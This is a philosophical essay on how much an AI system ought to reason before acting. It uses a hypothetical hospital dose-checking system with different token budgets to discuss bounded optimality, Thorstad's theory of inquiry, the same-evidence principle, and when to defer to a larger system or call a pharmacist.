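At the lowest token price, a budget of 100,000 tokens is better than one of 20,000 by only 0.004 units. Comparing the two budgets also takes reasoning, and using 20,000 tokens on the comparison would cancel that advantage. The book chapter *Inquiry* criticizes expected utility theory for what it implies about close calls like this and argues that a better theory would count the resources that deliberation uses. A system that used the 20,000-token budget here would have done nothing seriously wrong.

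The budget of 100,000 tokens is best only when 1,000 tokens cost less than 0.00025 units. Between that price and 0.04 the best budget is 20,000, and from there to about 0.22 it is 5,000. Above 0.4, even 500 tokens cost more than they save. The best budget depends on the price relative to the harm at stake, so ten times the harm has the same effect as a tenth of the price. Higher stakes therefore create a duty to think for longer only where longer thinking helps. Ten times the harm would raise the best budget for the urgent patient from 5,000 to 20,000, but it would change nothing at the standard price, where the harm would have to be 80 times greater before 100,000 tokens were worth using.

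### Judging the program instead of the single run

Good's rule is to find the best reasoning for each decision, but Russell and Subramanian object that finding it can be harder than making the decision. A chess computer that first had to work out which positions were most worth examining might run out of time before it examined any. They also reject "calculative rationality", which requires only that a system eventually produce the right answer, because a chess program can meet that standard and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long to move.

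They propose bounded optimality instead. A machine, M, can run only a certain set of programs, L. Let V(l, M, E) be the average value that program l produces on that machine over the environments, E, that it may face. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), for l in L,

which is the program in L with the highest average value. Designers choose programs, and programs then generate the individual thoughts and actions, so this standard asks only for something that a designer could in principle supply.

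Under this definition, a larger cap raises the standard only if it lets the system run a program better than any it could run before. The value of the best program can't fall, because the system can still run all the old ones. In the dosing case, at the standard price, that value rises from 0.19 to 1.40 when the cap goes from 500 to 20,000. It stays at 1.40 when the cap goes to 100,000, because the best program still stops at 20,000.

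Russell and Subramanian prove several results for a simple agent with a list of decision procedures, each with a quality q and a running time t. If the agent faces a known deadline, it should run the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If each unit of time lowers the value of the result by c, it should run the procedure with the highest q − ct, which is the rule used for the table.

An uncertain deadline can make it worth running a worse procedure first. Suppose the nurse may demand an answer at any point within the next 30,000 tokens, with every point equally likely, and the system has nothing to report until it completes a check. Ignoring the price of tokens, a single 20,000-token check avoids 0.6 units of harm on average, because it finishes in time only one time in three. If the system runs a 5,000-token check first and then the longer one, the average is

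(20/30) × 1.2 + (5/30) × 1.8 = 1.1.

If the system knew that it had time for the longer check, the quick one would be a waste.

Judging programs by their average results raises a worry familiar from rule utilitarianism, the theory that judges acts by the general policies behind them. The best policy can give a bad result in a particular case, and it seems perverse to stick to it when this is obvious. For example, a system might find two worrying entries after 19,900 tokens and stop at 20,000 because its program sets that limit. The program is at fault, since a better one would continue after two such entries. The best program will usually adjust its effort to what it finds instead of reasoning for the same length on every file. It will still get some files wrong, but only because they contain no sign that a program on that machine could have used to do better overall.

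### Thorstad's theory of right inquiry

Russell and Subramanian take the value of outcomes as given and ask what system to build. Thorstad (2024), in *Inquiry Under Bounds*, starts from moral philosophy and defends a consequentialist theory of inquiry for agents with limited capacities. *Inquiry under bounds (Part 3)*, a summary of the theory, explains that an inquiry is right if and only if it promotes the most expected value, with probabilities that come from the agent's total evidence. Value here includes health, wealth, knowledge and understanding. To inquire rationally, the agent must also respond to the reasons that make the inquiry right. If a budget of 20,000 tokens promoted the most expected value, a system that picked that budget at random would inquire rightly but not rationally.

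The theory also suggests how much logic a limited reasoner has to get right. *Inquiry under bounds (Part 4)* uses chess to argue that rationality requires some logical omniscience but not all of it, and that a consequentialist can specify how much. On this view, a player ought to see the consequences that are worth the effort of computing. The player isn't required to use methods beyond their abilities, since *Inquiry under bounds (Part 5)* accepts that "ought" implies "can".

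The phrase "total evidence" creates a problem because, by the usual laws of probability, any danger that a dosing file entails already has a probability of 1. If the urgent patient's file entails a danger, 20,000 tokens would have a net gain of 0.9 × 100 − 4 = 86 units, against 59 for 5,000 tokens, so the system ought to use 20,000, whereas it ought to use none if the file is safe. The right amount of thinking would then depend on whether the file hides a danger, which the system has to think to find out. The theory can guide a system only if it uses probabilities the system could have beforehand, such as those based on the 2 percent of files that hide a danger and the system's own record of finding them.

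Thorstad also insists on assessing the thinking and the action separately. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad 2022) describes a traveler who decides to book the first hotel room that costs under $150, is within five miles of a conference, has three stars and includes breakfast. That is a sensible way to search, but it makes her pass up an excellent $100 room six miles away for a mediocre one near her price limit. The economist Frank Knight would have said it was rational for her to be irrational. Herbert Simon would have called the booking rational because it came from appropriate deliberation. Thorstad says instead that she searched rationally and booked irrationally.

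This helps with the system that uses 20,000 tokens at the standard price and misses a danger, as it does one time in ten. It thought for the right length of time and still failed to reach a conclusion it owed. But Thorstad also describes a mother who is so busy with work, food and bills that she takes out a loan without thinking it through. She can't repay it, and her family loses its home. He holds that she divided her attention rationally but is still blameworthy for taking the loan. That seems harsh, because if she was right not to spend more thought on the loan, it is hard to blame her for lacking a conclusion that only more thought would have given her. The same goes for a system that rightly stops at 5,000 tokens for an urgent patient.

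In Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, a discussion of Thorstad's book, Alexandra Peláez points out that someone who investigates a conspiracy theory may be wasting her time and yet investigate it well, by using reliable sources and weighing counterevidence. So inquiry seems to have standards besides usefulness. Thorstad replies that his theory is compatible with this, because calling an inquiry good or bad of its kind is a claim about value. He adds that even if there were a special sense of "ought" that applied only to inquiry, his theory would still hold as an account of rationality in general. Either way, a system that spends exactly 20,000 tokens applying the wrong kidney formula has reasoned badly, and the token count alone doesn't show this.

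Jeremy Shipley argues that only evidence can justify a belief, but practical or moral considerations can affect how much evidence is enough. When the dosing system finds nothing after 20,000 tokens, 0.2 percent of such files are still dangerous, an expected harm of 0.2 units. That risk may be acceptable for a drug that treats a serious infection but too high for one that treats a mild rash. The system can therefore reason for long enough and still lack the evidence to approve a drug.

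Another objection to theories of this kind is that an agent's obligations may depend on where it happens to look. A dose checker with 500 tokens can consider only part of a file. If it happens to look at the right entries, it ought to refuse the dose; otherwise, it is permitted to confirm it. Forschler (2022), in *Reply to Jay on Subjective Consequentialism and Deontic Variance*, answers a version of this objection from Christopher Jay. He considers this variation harmless because it can result from the best strategy available to an agent with limited capacities.

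### A duty to think without consequentialism

Many people who reject consequentialism also believe that we sometimes have a duty to find things out, but they need another way to say how much inquiry it requires. A general duty to inquire doesn't help. Wieland (2020) observes in *Ethics of ignorance* that a duty to question all one's beliefs seems to be poor advice, and that a duty to reflect "to some reasonable degree" is too vague to be useful. The obvious alternative is to derive the duty to inquire from the other duties that the inquiry would help someone fulfill.

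Smith (2014), in *The Subjective Moral Duty to Inform Oneself before Acting*, argues that this derivation fails for theories that base duties on what the agent believes. Her main example is Claire, a manager who has to lay off either Max or Mina. Justice requires her to lay off whichever of them she believes is less productive. If she has no belief about who is less productive, the next best option is to lay off whoever she believes was hired more recently, who is Max. Claire could easily find out who is less productive, and it seems obvious that she should.

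On such a theory, however, Claire has no duty to lay off the less productive employee until she investigates. Investigating would create a weightier duty than the one she has now, and Smith doubts that anyone should create weightier duties just to fulfill them. *Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information* (Swenson 2016) quotes her comparison with Devon, whose two friends ask him to look after their pets, a cat and a goldfish, though each can easily find someone else. A promise to feed the cat would be weightier, but that gives him no reason to prefer it. Smith concludes that breaking a promise has negative moral value, while keeping one has no moral value of its own. If the same is true of all duties that agents create, Claire's conduct has zero moral value whether she investigates and lays off the right person or skips the investigation and lays off Max, so the theory can't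 require her to investigate.

Swenson replies that duties come with ideals, and that an option has more moral value the closer it comes to the relevant ideal, other things being equal. An employer who can't afford a living wage acts permissibly by paying as much as possible, but something regrettable remains. Similarly, there is something regrettable about Claire laying off Max without checking, but not about Devon choosing the goldfish. This explains the difference between the two cases but doesn't determine how much Claire should investigate. Swenson treats the intuition that she has a duty as evidence for how to assign the values, so his account can't settle cases where people's intuitions differ.

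Lee-Stronach, in *Duty and Ignorance*, reaches an answer using degrees of belief. Suppose laying off the right person has a value of 0 and laying off the wrong person about −1. If Claire is roughly 50 percent confident that Max is less productive, either choice has an expected value of about −0.5. After an investigation that is 99 percent accurate, the better choice has an expected value of about −0.01. Investigating is therefore worth about 0.49, and she ought to do it unless its drawbacks outweigh that gain. Lee-Stronach can accept Smith's claim that fulfilling a created duty is worth nothing, because the gain comes from being less likely to wrong someone. Smith could object that he has changed the theory, since Smith's version counts Claire as fulfilling her duty when she lays off Max in ignorance. But a theory that implies there is nothing wrong with that outcome is hard to defend.

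A duty to gather information may carry over to reasoning about information one already has. The forum post *Unawareness as a computational constraint* compares receiving an argument to receiving the result of a computation that one hadn't performed. For the dosing patient, it makes no difference whether the system learns of the danger from a new message or works it out from the file. Lee-Stronach's method applies in either case, provided the probabilities are those of a limited reasoner. If missing a danger has a value of −1, confirming without thinking has an expected value of −0.02, and thinking for 20,000 tokens improves it to −0.002.

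In one respect, a duty to reason is easier to justify than a duty to gather information. Smith's puzzle depends on inquiry creating the duty it is meant to help fulfill. New information changes what an agent ought to do relative to its evidence, but the dosing system's evidence stays the same when it works out what the file entails. On the ideal standard, it already had a duty to refuse the dose, and on the feasible standard, it had that duty if it could work out the danger. Either way, its reasoning uncovers a duty instead of creating one, so the puzzle doesn't arise.

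The puzzle does return for the operator. On the feasible standard, the operator creates a duty for the system by raising the cap. The solution Lee-Stronach suggests for Claire applies here too. The operator has a reason to raise the cap because it makes harm to patients less likely, and giving the system a more impressive duty has no value in itself.

Gathering information can also require wronging people in ways that reasoning does not. Lee-Stronach imagines that the manager can find out who is less productive only by violating the employees' privacy, which would count against investigating. A system can think harder about a file it already has without opening any more records. Reasoning can still invade privacy, as when a shop works out from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant, but that isn't a concern when a hospital checks a patient's dose.

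Someone who rejects consequentialism may also refuse to weigh a patient's safety against small savings. Any plausible theory will count delay against further thinking if it puts the patient herself at risk. But a hospital that has undertaken to protect her may not be entitled to count a few cents' worth of electricity in the same way. Leaving out such expenses reduces what counts against using more tokens, so the system owes more thinking. There is still a reason to limit tokens if the same hardware has to check other patients, to whom the hospital has the same duty.

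### The regress of deciding how to decide

Deciding how long to think takes thought, and so does deciding how much thought to give to that decision. Thorstad describes a series of decisions in which D₀ is what to do, D₁ is how to reason about D₀, D₂ is how to choose that way of reasoning, and so on. If a system had to solve every problem in the series before it could act rationally, it would never act.

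Some economists, including Lipman, have looked for a limit to the series, a single problem that covers every level. Thorstad objects that limited agents face nothing like this problem, and that it may have no solution. In one such model, Philippe Mongin found a solution only if the agent's deliberation leads to the same action in every situation, as it would for a dose checker that always confirms. The philosopher Jon Elster suggested that an agent should stop at some level and do something satisfactory. But stopping doesn't guarantee a satisfactory result, and the agent may need to deliberate about what would count as one.

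Thorstad's own solution is to assess each level of deliberation separately. The right way to reason about a dose is the one with the highest expected value, whether or not the system has worked that out. A budget of 20,000 tokens can be right even if nobody has proved it, just as a shortcut can be the quickest way home for someone who takes it out of habit. At high enough levels, the right amount of deliberation is none, because the possible benefit would not justify the compute.

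This stops the regress, but it doesn't help a system that has no idea which budget is best. Designers can do the higher-level thinking for it in advance. Suppose they spend 100 million tokens on tests and discover that 20,000 tokens per file is better than 5,000. At the standard price, the tests cost 2,000 units. The better budget gains 0.3 units per file, or 30,000 units over 100,000 files. The designers also had to decide how much testing to do, but with a margin that large, a rough estimate was enough. Because of the regress, nobody can prove that every level of a decision is optimal, but a judge doesn't need such a proof to decide whether a system thought for long enough.

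### Whether cheap compute makes the duty endless

If 1,000 tokens cost almost nothing, it can seem that a system should always think a little more. *How Much Should a Person Know?* (Hartford, 2019) describes a parallel problem about information. Samuel buys vegetables harvested by brutally exploited workers. If he could easily have found this out online, we are inclined to blame him for not knowing. But he could just as easily have found out countless other facts relevant to how he lives. Each inquiry is reasonable to ask of him, but all of them together would overwhelm him.

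The value of computation limits how much reasoning a single decision can warrant. After 20,000 tokens, the harm that the dosing system can still expect to miss is 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2 units per file, so further reasoning is worth at most that much, even if it finds every remaining danger. If 1,000 tokens cost the equivalent of 0.02 units of harm, the limit is another 10,000 tokens. At 0.0002 units, it is another million, so cheaper compute can greatly extend the duty to reason but doesn't make it endless.

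Spending more compute on one case may also harm other people, even when the compute seems free. Suppose a hospital has already paid for 50 million tokens a day and must check 10,000 files. If the system spends 5,000 tokens on each file, it avoids 12,000 units of harm. If it spends 20,000 on each, it gets through only 2,500 files and avoids 4,500 units. It should stop at 5,000 tokens per file, even though it could continue and stopping would save the hospital no money.

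Hartford's problem, however, comes mainly from the number of separate questions. A dose checker could also consider whether someone forged the consent form, whether the ward has too few nurses or whether the drug's manufacturer mistreats its workers. Hartford considers several ways to limit such demands and finds none adequate. "Ought" implies "can", but Samuel could nearly always do a little more. More important duties can override a duty to inquire, but most people spend little of their day on anything more important than avoiding serious wrongs. He can't restrict himself to what is in the news, because stories aren't chosen for their moral importance. Knowing about other subjects doesn't help either, since expertise on the endangered leopard toad wouldn't excuse his ignorance about the vegetables.

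Hartford points out that people are often unaware that a question has any moral stakes. In those cases, the principle that they should match their effort to the stakes can't help them decide how much to think.

A system that does the same job thousands of times has a partial answer that Samuel lacks, because its designers can learn how often problems occur. The dosing system cannot tell beforehand whether a particular file hides a danger, but it can use the fact that 2 percent of files do. If one file in 10,000 contains a forged consent form, the harm is 100 units, and 1,000 tokens of checking would detect half of the forgeries, then the check prevents an average of 0.005 units of harm per file. That is less than the check costs at the standard price of 0.02, but far more than it costs at 0.0002. As compute gets cheaper, more such checks become worth making, so the duty grows, beginning with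 the checks that do the most good for their cost.

Z Quanbeck, another contributor to Syndicate's discussion, raises a similar objection to Thorstad. Quanbeck argues that a theory that requires people to promote the most value seems to forbid them to read celebrity gossip when they could be finding out how to do more good. Thorstad replies that a theory can be demanding in two ways. Its requirements may be hard to work out, as with any theory that tells people to do what is best, though good options are often easy to find even when the best one isn't. Or it may require too much personal sacrifice, and readers who think so can add a permission for people to favor their own interests.

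Such a permission would do little to excuse an AI dose checker from further reasoning. A pharmacist may go home at the end of her shift because staying to recheck every file would take up her own evening. Unless the system has interests of its own, longer reasoning doesn't harm it, and only the burden on other people limits what it owes. It may therefore have a duty to keep thinking in cases where the pharmacist could reasonably stop. But its designers have no data on how often a kind of wrong occurs if nobody has noticed it yet, and Hartford's difficulty remains.

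## Comparing two systems with the same evidence and different compute

Under the feasible standard, the dosing systems with 500 and 20,000 tokens have different obligations, even though they have the same file. This can look like favoritism, because we think two physicians with the same test results should prescribe the same treatment, and a patient doesn't deserve less care because her hospital bought less compute.

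According to the same-evidence principle, agents who face the same choice with the same evidence have the same obligations. If the principle is true, the feasible standard is false.

1. Agents who face the same choice with the same evidence have the same obligations.
2. The two dosing systems face the same choice with the same evidence.
3. On the feasible standard, they have different obligations.
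4. So the feasible standard is false.

The principle comes from the theory of justified belief. In *Evidentialism*, Feldman and Conee (1985) hold that a belief is justified for someone exactly when it fits that person's evidence. In later work, they conclude that reasons which justify a belief for one person justify it for anybody who has them. Rosa (2016) quotes and rejects this conclusion in *In order to be rational you need to know how to reason*. Feldman and Conee think ability doesn't matter to justification, just as the standard for an A grade isn't flawed because most students in a course can't meet it.

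This supports the first premise less than it seems to. Feldman and Conee deny that people always have a moral obligation to believe what fits their evidence, since a justified belief can be vicious and lead to vicious acts. They also deny that every logical consequence of someone's evidence fits that evidence, because there are infinitely many consequences and ordinary evidence doesn't make it evident that each one follows. The dosing file entails the danger, but whether it makes the danger evident seems to depend on who reads it and for how long.

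In *Internalism Defended*, Feldman and Conee also commit themselves to a more cautious principle, that the same beliefs are justified for any two individuals who are exactly alike mentally. If a token cap isn't part of a system's mind, the two dosing systems are exactly alike mentally when they open the file. But once the small system has stopped and the large one has gone on to find the blood value, they differ mentally, so the principle no longer applies to them.

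### Resources as an input to the rule

Two people see a child drowning in a river, and only one of them can swim. They have the same evidence, but the swimmer ought to go in and the other ought to throw a rope or call for help. Both are under the same rule, to save the child by the best means they have, so this isn't a double standard. Obligation is then a function f(E, R) of evidence E and resources R, and two agents with the same evidence can have different obligations under the same function. The first premise is true only of agents who also have the same resources.

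A defender of the principle can object that swimming is a bodily ability, whereas the small system is able to refuse the dose. Suppose instead that the child is running out of air behind a door locked with a keypad. A note gives the code as the product of two four-digit numbers. One bystander can multiply such numbers in her head, and the other would need ten minutes, which is longer than the child has. Both are physically able to press the right keys. Yet it would be bizarre to fault the second bystander for not pressing them, and he ought to fetch an ax instead. Differences in reasoning speed affect people's obligations in much the same way as differences in swimming ability.

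Some real people differ this much. *Cognitive diversity and the contingency of evidence* (Lyons 2022) discusses calendar savants, who can often name the day of the week for a date decades away in under a second. Most of us know today's date and how leap years work, and these facts entail that January 27, 1927 was a Thursday. We would be guessing if we said so immediately, but a savant would not. Lyons concludes that what counts as evidence for a claim varies with the thinker's abilities.

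Rosa reaches a similar conclusion from the case of Amanda, who knows that p is true. It follows that if q implies not-p, then q is false, but Amanda hasn't learned enough logic to make the inference. She could only guess, and Rosa argues that nobody is entitled to a belief she could form only in the wrong way. If Amanda isn't entitled to the belief, she can hardly be obligated to form it. Rosa requires that the thinker know how to draw the inference, which fits a comparison between two different models better than it fits the dosing systems. These run the same trained model, so they have the same know-how, and the small system just has less compute for using it.

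### Whether intermediate results are new evidence

The second premise is also open to doubt. After a few thousand tokens, the large system has worked out figures that the small one lacks, and those figures may count as evidence.

In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) offer a model of thinking in which a person updates on the result of each reasoning step as they would on any other discovery. In one example, Watson can pay £5 for a bet that returns £100 if a complicated formula is true. The formula is a contradiction, but he can't see this at a glance. He works out when one part of it would be true, then the next part, updating his probabilities after each step. By the end, he gives the formula a probability of zero and declines the bet.

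The dosing system's probabilities can change in the same way. Suppose the part of the clearance formula that combines age and weight gives a low figure for one patient in ten, and all the patients in hidden danger are among them. When the system works out that this patient's figure is low, the probability of danger should rise from 2 percent to 0.02 / 0.1 = 20 percent. A new laboratory test could have raised it by the same amount.

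Lyons gives a test for when it is fair to expand the evidence like this. Suppose two people see litmus paper turn blue and conclude that the solution is alkaline, one because she knows what blue litmus indicates and the other as a guess. We can fairly say they had different evidence, because only one had the belief about litmus. But if we call everything that affects justification "evidence", the word becomes useless, so Lyons restricts it to what a thinker does or could base a belief on. The age-and-weight figure counts as evidence because the large system uses it in the next step of the calculation. The size of the cap doesn't, because no system infers from its cap that a dose is dangerous.

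*Reasoning as a source of justification* (2013) also supports counting such results, since it argues that reasoning can give a thinker new justification. Under the ideal standard, however, learning the figure changes nothing, because the file already entailed it.

This reply has more trouble if the large system is lazy and stops after 400 tokens. It then has no more results than the small system, so it has the same evidence. If the same-evidence principle is true and the small system has no obligation to find the danger, the lazy system has none either, and it has escaped its obligation by stopping early. To prevent this, we would have to count the results a system could have obtained as well as those it did obtain. Lyons's wording permits this, but then the two systems' evidence differs as soon as they open the file, and the principle no longer conflicts with the feasible standard.

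Intermediate results affect what a system ought to do next. A system that has to stop with the probability of danger at 20 percent ought not to confirm the dose, even though it has not found the danger. But intermediate results can't determine what the system ought to have worked out, because that depends on its resources.

### The same information for one task and not another

Even a single agent can have information in one sense and lack it in another. In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) use reverse phone books, which list the same entries as ordinary phone books but in order of number, to show that the arrangement of information determines what someone can readily do with it. Human memory works similarly. In their example, Jack has a neighbor, Beatrice Ogden, in apartment 23-H. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person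 in 23-H, but when asked who lives in 23-H, he can't remember.

Suppose Jack gets a letter for Beatrice Ogden by mistake. He ought to take it to 23-H. If smoke is coming from 23-H and a firefighter asks him for the name of the person inside, he ought to say that he can't recall it. He has the same information both times, but he would be at fault for failing to take the letter to 23-H and not for failing to give the name.

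Elga and Rayo represent such a person with an access table, which lists the information available to him for each kind of request. The small dosing system would have one too. If the nurse asks for the patient's blood value, the system can find it within 500 tokens. If she asks for the maximum dose for people who clear the drug slowly, it can read that off the data sheet. If she asks it only to confirm the dose, information about the danger is usually unavailable to it. So the same-evidence principle fails even for a single system with one file and one cap.

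Access tables don't depend on how a mind works inside. Elga and Rayo point out that information can serve as a "common currency" between creatures with radically different architectures, and a judge can similarly compare two unlike AI systems by giving both the same requests. The tables describe a system's limits but don't explain them. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz complains that the models of this kind he knows don't account for someone who can combine two or three facts but not seven or eight, which is the difficulty the dosing file poses.

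### Four kinds of conclusion

How far the two systems' obligations differ depends on the conclusion. Take four that follow from a patient's file:

- The patient is allergic to the drug, which the first page states. Both systems can reach this.
- The standard dose is dangerous because of the patient's kidneys. Only the large system can reach this reliably.
- One particular combination of the patient's 40 drugs is harmful, which a system could discover only by checking about a trillion combinations. Neither can reach this.
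- The standard dose is dangerous because of the kidneys, but the patient is urgent and delay costs ten times as much. The large system could reach this, but only by delaying treatment for longer than is worthwhile.

The table shows whether each system ought to reach the conclusion.

| Conclusion | Small system, ideal standard | Large system, ideal standard | Small system, feasible standard | Large system, feasible standard |
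|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy on the first page | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kidney danger | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmful combination of 40 drugs | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kidney danger, urgent patient | Yes | Yes | No | No |

In the urgent patient's case, the large system should stop at 5,000 tokens, which is too few to find the danger reliably. It is still obliged to think more than the small system, but not to find the danger.

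A fortyfold difference in compute changes what a system ought to conclude in only one of these cases under the feasible standard, and never does under the ideal standard. A system that overlooks the first page and one that fails to check a trillion combinations get the same verdict under the ideal standard, so a hospital that used only that standard couldn't tell a careless system from a limited one.

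The feasible standard also has the awkward result that a small difference in ability can make a large difference in obligation. With a threshold of about 0.9, a system that finds the danger 91 percent of the time has an obligation that a system with a rate of 89 percent lacks. This matters less in practice because the confidence each system is entitled to changes gradually with its ability. After a search that finds nothing, the remaining risk is 0.18 percent for the better system and 0.22 percent for the other, so they should be almost equally cautious.

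Being able to reach each of two conclusions also doesn't always oblige a system to reach both. Suppose a file may hide a kidney danger and a liver danger, and a proper search for either takes all 20,000 tokens. The large system can reach either conclusion but not both. It ought to search for whichever danger is more likely or worse, and it can't be at fault for failing to find both.

### Whether different systems need different norms

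Philosophers have usually described ideal rationality without limits on time or memory, and treated actual thinking as that ideal plus practical obstacles. Cummins, Poirier and Roth (2004), in *Epistemological strata and the rules of right reason*, argue that this is a mistake, because nobody can require an agent to do what it can't. Differences in architecture, goals and resources produce differences in capacity, some of which can't be removed. These differences therefore affect which principles of reasoning apply to an agent, and we should expect those principles to differ in important ways between brains, individual people and science. Cummins, in *Epistemological Norms and Resource Constraints*, adds that this has nothing to do with cultural relativism, because the norms vary because cognitive systems vary.

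Whether the two systems have different norms or one norm with different inputs depends on how specific a norm is. Take a patient on 20 drugs, who has 190 pairs of drugs to check. A system that can check every pair ought to do so, while one that can check only 50 ought to start with the pairs most likely to interact and report which ones it skipped. An engineer would have to write different instructions for the two systems, but both sets follow from a single rule, which is to use the available compute where it prevents the most harm. Because the same rule applies to both systems, the different instructions are not favoritism.

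The argument is also stronger for architecture than for token caps, since it relies on differences that nobody can remove. An operator can raise a 500-token cap in seconds. The cap limits what the system can do with this file, but it doesn't change what kind of reasoner the system is.

In *The responsibility of bounded agents*, Richard Lewis proposes, as a long-term goal, a moral code that is "parameterized" for types of computational architecture. The code would have the same form for every agent but yield different duties depending on the agent's architecture. Lewis wants to draw on reinforcement learning and bounded optimality, and thinks the code might also help with questions about the responsibility of people who have impaired cognitive control.

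Anyone who wrote it would face Carr's problem of deciding which limitations to hold fixed. If every fact about how a system computes counted as architecture, a model that had learned in training to skim long files would have lighter duties than one that read them carefully.

Lockie's *Perspectivism, Deontologism and Epistemic Poverty* describes a common objection to theories that tie justification to what a thinker can do, namely that they count people as justified even when their thinking is a poor guide to the truth. The small dosing system misses nine dangers in ten, yet on the feasible standard it may have met all its obligations. A system can meet its obligations and still do its job badly, so the hospital still has good reason to use a better one.

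### More virtue and more compute

Ethics has a similar proposal about character. People who rescued strangers from the Holocaust often say they were morally required to, while most of us regard such heroism as optional. Arridge (2025) argues in *Virtue, Reasons, And Moral Methodology* that both are right, because people have stricter obligations the more virtuous they are.

In Arridge's explanation, an act that would be morally best is optional if the agent's reasons of self-interest are strong enough to keep the moral reasons from making it required. The strength of those self-interested reasons depends partly on how much the agent cares about what is at stake for her, and selfless people care less about their own interests when those interests conflict with morality. Suppose two people who want a snack equally pass a homeless person on their way to buy it. The more selfless one cares less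 about satisfying that desire, so she may be required to hand over her change when the other is not.

Arridge notes that many games forbid experienced players moves that novices may make, but this is a poor model for treating systems with different compute budgets. Extra tokens let a system find something out without weakening its self-interested reasons. The less selfless passerby also has an option that the small system lacks, because he is able to give the money and may decline. The small system finds the danger one time in ten, and when it does, it must refuse the dose, just as the large system must.

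Arridge also mentions a view from the philosopher Richard Chappell that is closer to the case of compute. According to Chappell, whether moral reasons create a requirement depends on how much willpower the act would take, so virtuous people may have to do more because it is easier for them. If we substitute tokens for willpower, a model that reliably finds the kidney danger in 5,000 tokens owes the urgent patient that conclusion, while one that needs 20,000 does not. The cases still differ because exerting willpower burdens the person who acts, whereas using more tokens harms the patient through delay and costs the operator money.

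### What counts as one agent

A hospital can run the same model once on a file, 40 times on that file, or on thousands of files at once. We have to decide which of these we are judging before we ask what "the system" could have worked out. Cummins and colleagues' contrast between individuals and science suggests that a group can be subject to different norms from its members, but we still need a way to tell when several runs form a group.

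Several runs are best treated as one agent when their results can all affect the same decision in time. If a controller collects the results of 40 runs before answering the nurse, the whole system should be judged as one agent with 40 × 500 = 20,000 tokens. If the 40 runs answer 40 nurses about different patients and share no information, they are 40 agents with 500 tokens each, even though they use the same trained model. One of these agents should not be faulted for missing another's finding that it had no way of seeing.

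Two systems that use the same total number of tokens can differ in how likely they are to find the kidney danger. If the 40 runs are independent, at least one finds it about 98.5 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for a single run of 20,000 tokens. Blind spots shared across the runs would lower the 98.5 percent figure. The outcome also depends on how the controller combines the results. On average, only four of the 40 runs find the danger, so a majority vote would nearly always confirm the dose, while a controller that checks every reported danger would keep what those four runs found.

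Being in such a group also changes what a single run ought to do. A lone run that finds two worrying entries before reaching its cap can only answer cautiously, but a run in a group ought to pass the entries on, since another run may have found the third.

A whole deployment can detect patterns that no single run could, such as an unusual number of bleeds among patients on one drug. But it has thousands of files, so it differs from a single run in evidence as well as compute. That makes it the wrong unit for testing the same-evidence principle, though it is the right one for judging how a hospital divides its tokens among patients. The trained model alone is the wrong unit for either purpose, because it produces no decisions until somebody runs it. "The model could have found the danger" may be true only because a different run, with a larger budget, would have found it.

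### When the small system can see the large system's verdict

Elga and Rayo imagine that Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson learns that Moriarty has left the answer on a note within easy reach. Obviously he may read it. The note has no value under standard decision theory, which assumes logical omniscience, but it is very valuable to a limited reasoner.

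Rosa makes the related point that testimony can put a belief within someone's reach. Most people can't follow the reasoning behind a scientific theory, but they can reasonably accept it because they know the scientist is reliable. In the same way, if the small system has access to the large system's verdict, the danger is no longer beyond its reach, and it ought to take the verdict into account.

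Its own failure to find anything should carry little weight. Suppose that the large system raises a false alarm on 1 percent of safe files. When it reports a danger, the probability that there is one is

0.018 / (0.018 + 0.0098) ≈ 65 percent.

If the small system has searched the same file and found nothing, the probability falls only to about 62 percent, because the small system would usually find nothing even if there were something to find. The two systems are not equally good judges, so it would be a mistake to give their verdicts equal weight. The small system ought to withhold its confirmation, but if the large system has also named the three entries, the small one can repeat the calculation within its own compute limit. A large system working with a small one should therefore send its reasons as well as its verdict.

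A verdict of "no danger found" is harder to use, because the small system can't check it with little compute. It has to rely on the large system's record, which leaves a risk of 0.20 percent. If the small system also searches and finds nothing, the risk falls to 0.18 percent at best, and falls less if the two systems tend to miss the same dangers.

Feldman and Conee discuss a physicist who is so pleased with his paper that he doesn't hear a colleague's devastating objection. They say his belief in his theory is still justified, because the objection never became part of his evidence. Even if they are right about justified belief, the same reasoning would be a poor excuse if a dose checker didn't open the large system's warning. Reading the warning would have taken a few tokens and might have prevented serious harm.

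How far the small system should defer depends on how much more reliable the large one is on that kind of question. The large system is far more reliable at finding hidden dangers in dosing files. It has no comparable record on deciding who should receive a donated kidney, so its longer thinking gives the small system little reason to adopt its answer there. The small system should still read the large one's reasoning, which may include a consideration it missed.

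## When the budget is too small: what the system should do and who answers for it

Under the feasible standard, the dosing system with 500 tokens has no obligation to find the hidden danger. It still has to answer the nurse, and the calculations of how long it should think left out the option of consulting anyone. Suppose a pharmacist is on duty. Asking her to check a file counts as a loss of 1 unit, for her time and a short delay, and she always finds a danger if there is one.

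### When to call the pharmacist

The system should refer a file if confirming the dose has an expected harm of more than 1 unit. Let p be the chance that it finds a hidden danger. Two percent of files hide one, so the system misses a danger in a share 0.02(1 − p) of all files. It finds nothing in a share 1 − 0.02p. After a search that finds nothing, the expected harm of confirming is therefore

100 × 0.02(1 − p) / (1 − 0.02p).

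With 500 tokens, p is 0.1 and the result is 1.8 / 0.998, or about 1.80 units. With 20,000 tokens, p is 0.9 and the result is 0.2 / 0.982, or about 0.20 units. The system with 500 tokens ought to refer the file, and the one with 20,000 may confirm the dose.

The small system's low success rate excuses it from finding the danger, but also gives it a duty of caution that the large system lacks. Not every excused system has this duty. With 5,000 tokens, the system finds the danger six times in ten, which is too seldom to put the danger within its reach, but the remaining harm is only 0.81 units, so it may confirm. A system should refer the case if its success rate is below about 0.51. This threshold rises with the stakes, and if a missed danger did five times as much harm, even the large system ought to call the pharmacist.

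Smith, in *The moral clout of reasonable beliefs*, describes a physician's assistant, Brad, who confuses two migraine drugs and injects into a muscle one that should be given by drip, and his patient loses her arm. The correct method was on the label, but Brad felt sure he remembered it. Smith thinks his mistake was to act too soon, because he had the better option of reading the label first. We can say this without claiming that he should already have known the right method. Similarly, we can fault the small system for confirming a dose when it could have called the pharmacist, even though it had no obligation to find the danger itself.

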